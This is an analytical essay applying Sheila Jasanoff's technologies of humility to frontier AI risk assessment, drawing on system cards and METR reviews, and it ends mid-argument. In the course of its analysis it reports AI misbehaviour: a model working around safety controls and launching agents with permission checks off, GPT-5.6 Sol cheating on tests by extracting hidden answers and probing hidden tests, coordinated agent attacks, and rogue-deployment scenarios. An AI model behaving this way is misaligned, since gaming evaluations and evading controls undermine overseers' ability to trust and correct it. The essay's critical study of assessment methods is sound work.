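# Technologies of humility and civic epistemology as alternatives to expert AI risk assessment

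## How the risks of frontier AI are assessed now

Technologies of humility are institutional methods for dealing openly with what is unknown, contested or uncontrollable in decisions about science and technology. The term comes from Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies. She proposes them as a complement to predictive tools such as risk assessment, which in her view seem to offer more control than they can provide. Civic epistemology, another of her ideas, is the set of culturally specific ways a public expects experts and officials to produce, test and use knowledge for collective decisions.

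Jasanoff developed both ideas by studying older subjects, such as chemicals and biotechnology. She has said little about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so other people have to do most of the work of applying her ideas to it. They have to start from current practice, in which specialists estimate how much harm a new model could do and whether it is safe enough to release. Many of these specialists work for the companies that build the models.

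### The four steps

In expert risk assessment, specialists identify possible harms and estimate them, usually in terms of severity and likelihood. The practice is much older than AI, and its steps are easier to see with a chemical plant that has a storage tank than with a language model.

The assessors first name the hazards: the tank could leak, burn or burst. Next they estimate how bad each outcome would be and how often to expect it. Suppose a leak would injure 40 people and happens on average once in 200 years. The expected harm is then 40/200, or 0.2 injuries a year. With several possible outcomes, each with a yearly probability *p* and a severity *s*, the assessors add up the products:

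$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

In the third step they compare *R* with a standard of acceptability. If the standard is 0.1 injuries a year, the tank does not meet it, so in the fourth step they choose a safeguard, such as a second valve that halves the chance of a leak, and recalculate *R*.

Unlike the other two numbers, the standard of 0.1 can't come from an experiment, because somebody has to decide how much injury the neighbours should put up with in return for what the plant makes. The probability of "once in 200 years" comes from the records of many similar tanks. A frontier AI model has no such record on the day of its release, and the disasters that most worry its developers have never happened. Assessors of frontier AI therefore use a substitute for *p*. They test what the model can do and compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer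 has said that added safeguards apply.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Andrew Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, sorts the gaps in an assessor's knowledge into four conditions, according to whether knowledge of the possible outcomes is firm or problematic and whether knowledge of their probabilities is firm or problematic.

| | Outcomes: firm knowledge | Outcomes: problematic knowledge |
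|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities: firm knowledge** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities: problematic knowledge** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Stirling uses "risk" only for the top left cell, though in everyday speech the word covers all four. The calculation for the storage tank works as intended only in that cell. The AI examples that follow are illustrations and do not come from Stirling.

*Risk.* A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, the company reported that Mythos 5.1 had sometimes worked around safety controls during internal use, or started helper agents with their permission checks off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. The event has a clear description and somebody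 counted it. (The count leaves out whatever the monitoring missed, so even this cell is not quite clean.)

Under *uncertainty*, the outcome is known but its probability is not. An example is a person with modest training using a model to make a known biological weapon. Nobody has a defensible figure for how likely this is, because it depends on how many people would try, how much the model would help them and where else they would fail. If the assessors knew only that the tank would leak somewhere between once in 20 years and once in 20,000, the expected harm would lie between 2 injuries a year and 0.002, and they could not tell whether it met the standard.

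*Ambiguity.* A developer can measure quite precisely how often a model gives matching treatment to political prompts from the left and the right. People will still disagree about whether matching treatment is fair, or whether it sometimes makes a weak claim seem as strong as a good one. More measurement does not settle this, because they disagree about what counts as harm.

*Ignorance* means not knowing which outcomes are possible, as opposed to not knowing how likely they are. No one can give an example in advance. The nearest thing to one in frontier AI is a kind of misbehaviour that has no test because no one has thought of that misbehaviour.

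The Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research body, observes that decision-makers and their advisers often neglect conditions beyond calculable risk, or treat them as if they were calculable.

### One assessment from start to finish

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published the same day, contains the results of its assessment.

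Anthropic had a list of catastrophic hazards before it tested Opus 5.5. It keeps the list in two documents: the Responsible Scaling Policy, its own framework for catastrophic risks, and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which records how the company meets legal duties in California and the European Union. The list covers chemical and biological weapons, models that act against human intentions in high-stakes settings, and AI that dramatically speeds up research in sensitive fields, including AI. Anthropic also tested the model on hacking, child safety, mental health, election integrity and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

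The Mythos 5.1 card, published three weeks earlier, describes the procedure. Anthropic's staff generally test several snapshots of a model during training, then judge the version meant for release in light of the trend. They use automated tests, red teaming (experts try to get dangerous help out of the model) and uplift trials, which measure how much further people get with the model than without it. Some tests use a "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without safeguards, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. If a model does not push the frontier, the staff may skip laborious work such as uplift trials because they consider the results unlikely to change the assessment.

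Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which concerns known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

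Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it has assumed that its recent models do and applied the safeguards. It argued that Opus 5.5 was below the CB-2 threshold because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. Anthropic had listed those weaknesses as weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that take an expert to catch.

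The verdict on Opus 5.5 thus rests partly on tests of another model, Mythos 5.1, and those tests relied a good deal on experts' judgement. Experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert placed it at the world-leading level, which supports the finding on CB-2.

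The results of a second exercise point somewhat the other way. Frontier Design, an outside group, paired each of five PhD-level biologists with a language-model expert and had the pairs plan a defence of crops against an engineered fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the plant pathologists' plans from the general microbiologists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design and Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario, while specialists keep a modest edge. The scores alone do not establish how small that edge can be while the model still "falls short of CB-2".

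Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be as good as Mythos 5.1 at AI research, or slightly better, and far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers. The company's internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development for any sustained period.

Misalignment means that a model's aims or behaviour depart from what its developers intend, and it is the risk for which assessors have the least to count. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from it as "low". The argument is in the company's *Risk Report* (2026), which dates from August and covers its models and actions up to 15 July, nearly ten weeks before the release of Opus 5.5. One of the report's eight main claims is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and testers at least have observations that bear on this. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about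 is very unlikely. A third is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which would mean that it omits no important route to disaster. In Stirling's terms, Anthropic is assigning a likelihood to matters that fall under ignorance. It also lists as reasons for doubt that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

This rating had changed over the summer. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on an earlier assessment of "very low" for a comparable model. By 1 September the rating was "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

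The rating stayed at "low" despite good test scores. Opus 5.5 did better than any model Anthropic had tested on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through simulated situations, roughly 2,000 of them according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). In a separate evaluation, it tried to get around the limits set for it about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026). Keeping the rating at "low" seems reasonable, because a better score on known tests is weak evidence about behaviour the tests do not cover. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it had extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and that the testing "still has limits".

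Anthropic then added safeguards to Opus 5.5, including the same expanded biological protections as Fable 5.1. It sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Help Net Security reports that it also added a classifier, a program that screens coding agents' actions before they run. Biologists can apply for wider access if the restrictions hinder their work.

### Who judged and who could check

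Anthropic made all of these determinations itself. It also ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. Its summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluations gives no comparable breakdown of who ran them. Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 before its release.

METR's role was narrow, as METR acknowledged. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days under an unpaid agreement, and used five tasks to judge whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. Its staff drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and METR did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic fairly describes the outside findings as consistent with its own determination on AI research, but they do not check the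 CB-2 verdict or the word "low". Readers of the card can follow the reasoning but cannot repeat tests that depend on unreleased snapshots.

Outside evaluators sometimes get more information, on terms the developer agrees to. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and so examined the company's argument as well as its model.

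Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test frontier models and publish some of what they find. Regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office, oversee developers' legal duties to assess and reduce serious risks. Renn, Klinke and van Asselt (2011), in *Coping with Complexity, Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Risk Governance*, use "governance" for all the actors and processes that lead to collectively binding decisions, and apply the idea to risk policy. The release of Opus 5.5 fits that description only loosely, because one company made the decision, although laws and outside testers had some influence on it.

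### Jasanoff and her field

Researchers in science and technology studies have long asked who should take part in such decisions. They examine how scientists come to agree on facts, how technologies take the form they do, and how courts, officials and publics accept or resist both. They study expert knowledge as something people make in institutions, with budgets, habits and interests. They can do so without holding that the knowledge is false.

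Jasanoff founded and directs the field's programme at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's public policy school. She has written or co-written ten books, and in 2022 she won the Holberg Prize, a major award in the humanities and social sciences. Her early work was on science and the law, and a fellow grant-holder asked her at the time whether there was really anything to write about. Much of her research compares countries. With a colleague at Cornell University, she led a project that followed COVID-19 policies in 16 countries and examined health, the economy and politics together.

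She set out her position on self-governance in a 2022 conference call for alumni and friends of Harvard Kennedy School. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, China and Britain had held the first international summit on human genome editing, and her programme wanted to turn the discussion away from governance by scientists alone. She said that people in her field do not think it adequate to delegate power over a frontier technology to the scientists who work on it. She wanted to keep open the questions of who takes part, who is left out, and whether the issues are framed well. She was speaking of gene editing. Her objection seems to apply also to a company that sets its own capability thresholds and decides whether its own model has crossed them, though this is an inference rather than her claim.

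## Technologies of hubris and the limits of predictive assessment

The general form of this objection is nearly twenty years older than the conference call. Jasanoff's *Technologies of Humility* (2003), published in the journal *Minerva*, began with a series of disasters: the gas leak at a chemical factory in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in 1986, blood supplies contaminated with the AIDS virus, and mad cow disease. To Jasanoff, these showed that people have less control over large technological systems than they claim. They also cast doubt on the common view that expert advisers establish the facts away from politics and officials then act within the limits those facts set. She doubted both that experts work this way and that a democracy should want them to.

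### What the term covers

Jasanoff describes technologies of hubris as predictive methods that governments developed to reassure the public and to keep science and industry moving. A "technology" here is a procedure rather than a machine. Her examples are risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis (comparing a policy's total expected gains and losses, usually in money) and climate modelling. Their developers generally meant these methods to make management and control easier, even where uncertainty is high.

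The term "technologies of hubris" is harsher than Jasanoff's argument. She grants that these methods bring discipline to analysis. She describes how the social sciences first made poverty, unemployment and disease visible as problems, often so that governments could use such methods to manage them. She also complains that the unknown side of technology escapes "the discipline of analysis", which suggests that she values analysis.

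Climate modelling shows that a method on Jasanoff's list of technologies of hubris can still alert people to danger. Climate models are a large part of the reason anyone takes a slow, long-term threat seriously, and Jasanoff herself counts climate change among the signs that something has gone wrong.

She wrote about governments, while companies do most of the assessment of frontier AI, but the two cases are more similar than they seem. In the same paper, she notes that governments often leave safety studies to the producer, that producers and regulators negotiate how much the producer has to find out, and that trade secret rules can make the results hard to check.

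### Three separate claims

Jasanoff finds three limitations in predictive methods. A method could suffer from any one of them without the others, so they need separate tests.

She calls the neglect of uncertainty and ambiguity "a kind of peripheral blindness". Analysts concentrate on what they know, then become overconfident about how accurate and complete their picture is. Well-defined, short-term risks get more attention than indeterminate, long-term ones, especially in cultures that are optimistic about technology. Skilled work also gives the impression that its makers have thought of everything. In Stirling's terms, they work in the cell marked "risk" and overlook the other cells in the table. This argument combines a claim about what analysts study with a claim about how much they think they have covered, and for AI one can be true without the other.

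Jasanoff's political claim is that predictive methods pre-empt public discussion. People struggle to get a hearing for legitimate objections that they cannot put in the experts' terms. Experts who claim to be objective hide the judgements they have made, and because they also decide where objective analysis ends and politics begins, nobody else gets to argue about that boundary. One of her examples is the "maximally-exposed person", an imaginary neighbour whom regulators use when they set limits on toxic air pollution. Assessors have to decide how this person lives. If they assume 70 years at the factory fence, the estimated dose is more than twice what it would be for 30 years (the numbers are an illustration, not hers), and measuring the air cannot show which assumption is correct.

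The remaining claim is about framing, the choice of what the problem is. Jasanoff argues that predictive methods cannot easily absorb a challenge that comes from outside their starting assumptions. Her main case is toxicity testing. Scientists had refined their tests for years, yet went on assuming that people meet one chemical at a time, which is plainly false. Suppose a worker breathes three solvents, each with a safe limit of 10 units, and takes in 6 units of each. Every solvent passes its own test. If all three damage the liver in the same way and the effects simply add up, the worker's exposure as a multiple of the safe limit is

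$$\frac{6}{10}+\frac{6}{10}+\frac{6}{10}=1.8$$

Some mixtures do more harm than the sum of their parts, and for those even 1.8 is too low. Better tests of each solvent alone would not help.

Jasanoff uses Bhopal as an example of a lesson only partly learned. A factory of American design released methyl isocyanate, a deadly gas, and killed thousands of people. The international chemical industry responded with many improvements to its internal accounting and risk communication, but it did not develop methods for assessing the risks of moving a technology between very different industrial cultures.

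These cases illustrate the claim more than they prove it. Testing chemicals one at a time may be all that a laboratory can do, since 1,000 chemicals in use make 499,500 possible pairs, even before counting larger mixtures. But Jasanoff's complaint still holds, because she objects to decision-makers proceeding as if mixtures did not matter after assessors have found them too messy to analyse.

### A judgement inside a number

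METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is a good test of her political claim. METR staff proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The hours measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works alone, and the model is usually much faster than the person.

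The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* begins with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

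where *t* is the time a person needs, *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of success, *β* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With *h* at 2 hours and *β* at 1, the model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

To fit the curve, METR has to mark every run as a success or a failure. This was difficult when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as set. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden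 tests.

METR calculated the horizon three ways.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The largest value, 270 hours, is about 24 times the smallest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven full-time working weeks and puts 11.3 hours at roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

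More runs would not settle which row to use, because that depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer who needs a long engineering task done properly would count cheating as failure. Someone worried about models getting past restrictions might count the run with the hidden source code as a success. Excluding the attempts, which sounds neutral, left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

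The stated uncertainty doesn't cover this choice. The interval in the first row stops at 40 hours, below both of the other estimates. A January note by one of the measure's main authors explains that such intervals come from recalculating the horizon on random samples of the tasks (METR, 2026). This method accounts for chance in which tasks the suite contains, but it cannot account for the decision about what counts as success, which had a larger effect on the estimate here.

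The number therefore depends on a judgement, as Jasanoff would expect. Her further charge, that experts hide such judgements behind claims of objectivity, does not apply here. METR published all three values, identified its standard method, and wrote that it considered none of them a robust measurement. It also warned that the wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats. It is hard to see what else METR could have disclosed about the scoring.

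METR's next step is more exposed to her criticism. It still had to reach a view, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and had not reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers have much less to go on if they want to dispute the weight METR gave those scores than if they want to argue with it about cheating.

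*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, reports that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said AI was speeding up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was more doubtful in the private version. Its central estimate was slightly under 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

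The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because a threshold turns an uncertain estimate into a yes or a no, and the company did this in private. The public read "not yet" in August and learned in November how close the estimate had been to the threshold. This is much closer to what Jasanoff describes than the GPT-5.6 Sol case is.

### Distant dangers and present ones

Her account of what analysts pay attention to fits frontier AI badly. She expected them to prefer well-defined, short-term risks, but a good part of this field does the reverse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts scenarios in which people lose control of AI by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start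 a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought small ones plausible but did not think the agents could make them highly robust.

Frontier AI assessors may overlook slower and more ordinary effects. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl could give benchmark scores for mathematics and science to within a few points, but they wrote that the impacts on society were "harder to evaluate", since real problems are messier than test questions and people need time to fit AI into their work. Effects that are harder to evaluate are not necessarily neglected, so this is only a suspicion, though it is the opposite of Jasanoff's.

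Jasanoff's criticism of predictive assessment is stronger when it concerns overconfidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was "very low". In a review published that May, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

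METR still agreed with Anthropic's "very low" assessment, because METR's own later evaluations supported it and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key field. But Anthropic itself had not shown that the assessment was correct.

Cotra (2026), writing from inside the field in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent, "to put it generously". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on a developer's alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game them. If she is right, a rating such as "low" is closer to a considered opinion than to a measurement. Anthropic does list its reasons for doubt, but most people will remember the one-word rating.

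### One model at a time

Like tests of single chemicals, tests of frontier models examine one thing in isolation, though Jasanoff has not drawn this comparison. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained. According to the January note, most human projects lasting months need collaboration, and none of the tasks involves any back-and-forth with a person. Each system card likewise assesses one model. But harm may come from a combination, such as many copies of a model working together, or a model and a careless company. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

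By then, however, METR had changed the unit of assessment. In February and March it assessed whole companies rather than single models, included agents in internal use, and did not wait for a product release. It grouped its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, so that a company's monitoring and security counted as well as the model's abilities. METR made this fairly large revision to its frame before the July attack. The revision would refute Jasanoff if she claimed that predictive assessors never revise their assumptions.

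Jasanoff wrote that experts tend to accept the lessons that are compatible with where they started. The people who moved METR from assessing models to assessing companies were specialists in AI risk, and their new question, whether agents could escape control, was a bigger version of the old one. METR's complaint that Anthropic had overlooked partial automation was also a correction from one group of experts to another. In the same paper, Jasanoff asks whether it is enough to assess a technology's consequences, or whether its aims need evaluating too. Somebody who thinks a more capable model serves no purpose worth the disruption cannot express that view through a time horizon or a capability threshold, however much the tests improve.

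### What the assessors can say for themselves

Assessors can say that they already state their uncertainty. The January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and its author admits having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

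The note is a good answer to the charge that assessors don't notice uncertainty in their own measurements. It is a weaker answer to the charge that technical work gives an impression of completeness, since the author wrote it in response to people who were overstating the precision of the results by repeating the figure without the interval.

Assessors can also point to outside review. METR caught the miscounted survey answer. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The terms of its reviews have also improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings on risk. It can require narrow redactions,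 which METR may dispute in public.

METR is frank about the limits of its reviews. OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. It also reported that OpenAI's review had changed none of its conclusions. In the exercise with four companies, any participant could withdraw without the public being told. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Developers also choose their reviewers and do not have to wait for them to finish. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute bypassed all of GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test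 the final version.

The difficulty is clearest in the most thorough review so far, in which METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Staff in an informal poll put their own gain at up to 12 times, but METR dismissed the poll as very weak evidence. Although the review was careful, the reviewers disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR conceded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

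Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would make the risks worse. He may well be right. Jasanoff's political claim centres on judgements passed off as objective, which nobody is doing here. The problem is that the evidence is secret, and even an expert with perfect humility would have to withhold it. Her passing remark about trade secrets in product testing fits the case better than her theory of objectivity does.

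She does not really answer the objection that a risk without a number is harder to contest. METR could challenge "not yet by a factor of 2" because it could recalculate the factor. Had Anthropic written only that research was going faster but not worryingly so, no reviewer could have answered with 1.97. Using a number also makes the judgement about cheating visible, because METR had to choose a scoring rule, and other people can try a different one and see how the result changes. Cotra argues for transparency on similar grounds, since she thinks nobody can build safety standards on opaque judgement.

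Jasanoff could answer that only people who argue in numbers can contest a number. That seems right, so the charge of pre-empting politics holds even where the charge of concealment fails. Her critique is fairly weak against METR's published measurements, because any expert can examine and challenge the judgements in them, though someone whose objection isn't quantitative cannot. It is much stronger against capability thresholds and one-word risk ratings, where the company sets the cutoff, holds most of the evidence and announces whether its model exceeds it.

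## Technologies of humility and the case for a public role

Jasanoff proposed technologies of humility partly to give people whose objections aren't quantitative another way to influence the decision. In the 2003 paper, she describes them as methods, "or better yet institutionalized habits of thought". An institutionalised habit is one that an organisation keeps up no matter who works there. For example (not her example), surgical teams count the swabs after an operation even when the surgeon is certain that none is missing, so that the hospital doesn't depend on the surgeon's certainty.

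Technologies of humility complement prediction, so toxicologists would still test solvents and METR would still fit its curves. Experts, officials and citizens would also ask what the tests leave out, which value judgements the technical work contains, and how people in other positions see the matter.

### Four questions

Jasanoff draws four focal points from research on technological disasters and on risk analysis, and gives a question for each. The last column of the table applies them to frontier AI as an illustration, which she has not done herself.

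| Focal point | Jasanoff's question | A version for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | What is the purpose? | What is the model for, and would something less capable do? |
| Vulnerability | Who will be hurt? | Who could least protect themselves, or recover, if someone misused it? |
| Distribution | Who benefits? | Who gets the income and the control, and who bears the risk? |
| Learning | How can we know? | After an incident, whose explanation does the developer hear? |

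When an issue is framed too narrowly, too broadly or wrongly, the solution is flawed in the same way. If officials believe violence is genetic, for example, they may not look for social influences they could change. Jasanoff complains that few governments have a systematic way to revise their first framing of an issue.

Jasanoff argues that risk analysts assessing vulnerability treat people as passive objects in the path of a hazard. They sort populations by physical and biological markers, such as age or genetic predisposition, and leave out history, place and social connections, which may determine who recovers. She wants people to take part in analysing their own vulnerability.

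Questions of distribution tend to go to ethics committees, which Jasanoff thinks governments often use at the end of the process to reassure the public. The word "ethics" is also too narrow, because a major technology redistributes income and power as well as raising moral problems. She wants experts, officials and citizens to discuss these effects while research and development are still at an early stage.

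Learning is the least obvious of the four. Jasanoff argues that even an undoubted failure has several plausible causes, and that people in power and people at the margins may see its origins differently. She would therefore have societies compare the explanations instead of looking for a single cause. She is responding to theorists of institutional learning, who tend to assume that a correct lesson exists and that the only problem is getting people to accept it.

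She calls her four points pebbles thrown into a pond, with "untested force". "Untested" is accurate, because the paper contains a proposal and many examples of failure without it, but no evidence that institutions that adopt it make better decisions.

### What sets it apart from similar ideas

Personal modesty is neither necessary nor sufficient for Jasanoff's technologies of humility. An agency may employ modest scientists and still have no procedure for hearing anyone else, and rules can force even an arrogant scientist to respond to a panel of local residents.

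The precautionary principle is a rule for acting on incomplete evidence. Under the version that governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Once decision-makers have identified a threat, the principle favors precaution. Jasanoff's four questions don't favor any particular decision, so people who had worked through them could still decide to release a model.

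Estimating uncertainty is also different from questioning the framing. METR took the scoring rule as given when it calculated its interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone questioning the framing would ask why METR measures hours.

The most similar proposal is extended peer review, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed from a background in the philosophy of science. They picture policy-relevant science as three nested circles. Ordinary research is in the middle. Around it is consultancy, in which experts apply available knowledge to well-understood problems. The outermost circle, "post-normal science", contains the uncertain and disputed knowledge behind many decisions on health, safety and the environment. Review by fellow scientists cannot guarantee the quality of this knowledge, so Funtowicz and Ravetz would add reviewers from among the people a decision affects.

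Jasanoff agrees with most of this, though she dislikes the label and thinks "socially-relevant knowledge" would do as well. Her proposal differs mainly in starting earlier. Reviewers, however many there are, need a piece of science to review, while she asks about a study's purpose before anyone has commissioned it.

### Ignorance that somebody chose

In *Humility in Pandemic Times*, part of a 2021 Boston Review forum on COVID-19, Jasanoff examined an index that scored countries on their pandemic readiness, the Obama administration's pandemic playbook, and an editorial by Harvey Fineberg that called for unified command. All three suited a country whose citizens would set politics aside and comply, but Americans did not.

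Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist, objected in Boston Review that Jasanoff had treated two kinds of limitation as one. Humility is appropriate for things nobody can predict, but other gaps exist because of choices about what to study. The readiness index had no variables for political polarisation, trust or income inequality. Early models from Imperial College London and the University of Washington, which influenced policy in Britain and the United States, concentrated on short-term health outcomes. They left out the effects of isolation, domestic violence, delayed treatment and missed childhood vaccinations, all of which researchers could have studied. Pamuk argued that a call for humility in such cases can absolve the scientists and officials who failed to find out, and can deflect fair criticism by suggesting that ordinary people don't grasp how uncertain science is.

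In *Final Response*, Jasanoff answered that she was recommending institutional mechanisms rather than an attitude. These mechanisms would bring memory, experience and concern for justice into public policy, alongside a collective practice of asking why societies keep making the same mistakes. She agreed with Pamuk that choices produce gaps, and said this was why framing has to come first. She pointed out that as late as January 2021, the public health expert Margaret Hamburg was blaming the American failure on gaps in knowledge about controlling the pandemic. Jasanoff took this as a call for more biology and better management that still left out the politics.

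This answers part of the objection. A planning office that routinely asked who would be hurt would probably have noticed that its index left out inequality. But Pamuk worried mainly about responsibility, and institutions can plead ignorance just as people can. The four questions don't distinguish a gap that nobody could have closed from one that somebody left open to save money. Jasanoff also doesn't always use "humility" in the institutional sense. In 2022, Jasanoff wrote for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asking for "more humility in admitting where science falls short", which is the kind of admission that worried Pamuk.

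One repair, which neither of them proposes in the exchange, would be to make assessors state for each gap whether they could have closed it, what resources that would have taken, and who decided to leave it open. Anthropic partly does this when it explains why its staff may skip uplift trials for some models. Readers can then argue about whether the resources saved justified the gap. They can't argue this way about a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has imagined, and humility seems the right response there.

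### Why bring in the public?

Jasanoff believes that wider public engagement would improve the answers to all four questions, but she thinks participation alone is not enough. People may lack the knowledge or money to use a formal procedure, and the procedure may open only after experts have dropped the alternatives.

Openness can also make a dispute worse. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama added a last-minute clause to a spending bill that gave the public access to data from publicly funded research. His target was a Harvard study of fine particles in the air, which the Environmental Protection Agency had used to justify a strict standard. Jasanoff treats the clause as a way for interested parties to attack the researchers' work rather than deliberate over it.

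She also notes that official participation leaves out the decisions companies make while designing a product. Her example is a technique for making crop seeds sterile so that farmers could not save and replant them. When rumours spread that Monsanto might acquire it, a campaign group nicknamed it "Terminator" after the film, found allies such as the Rockefeller Foundation, and forced the company to back down. The public influenced the decision, but only through a media campaign against one product. Frontier AI companies also make many of their decisions during product design.

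Her paper does not set out the case for a public role as a formal argument. One way to reconstruct it uses four premises:

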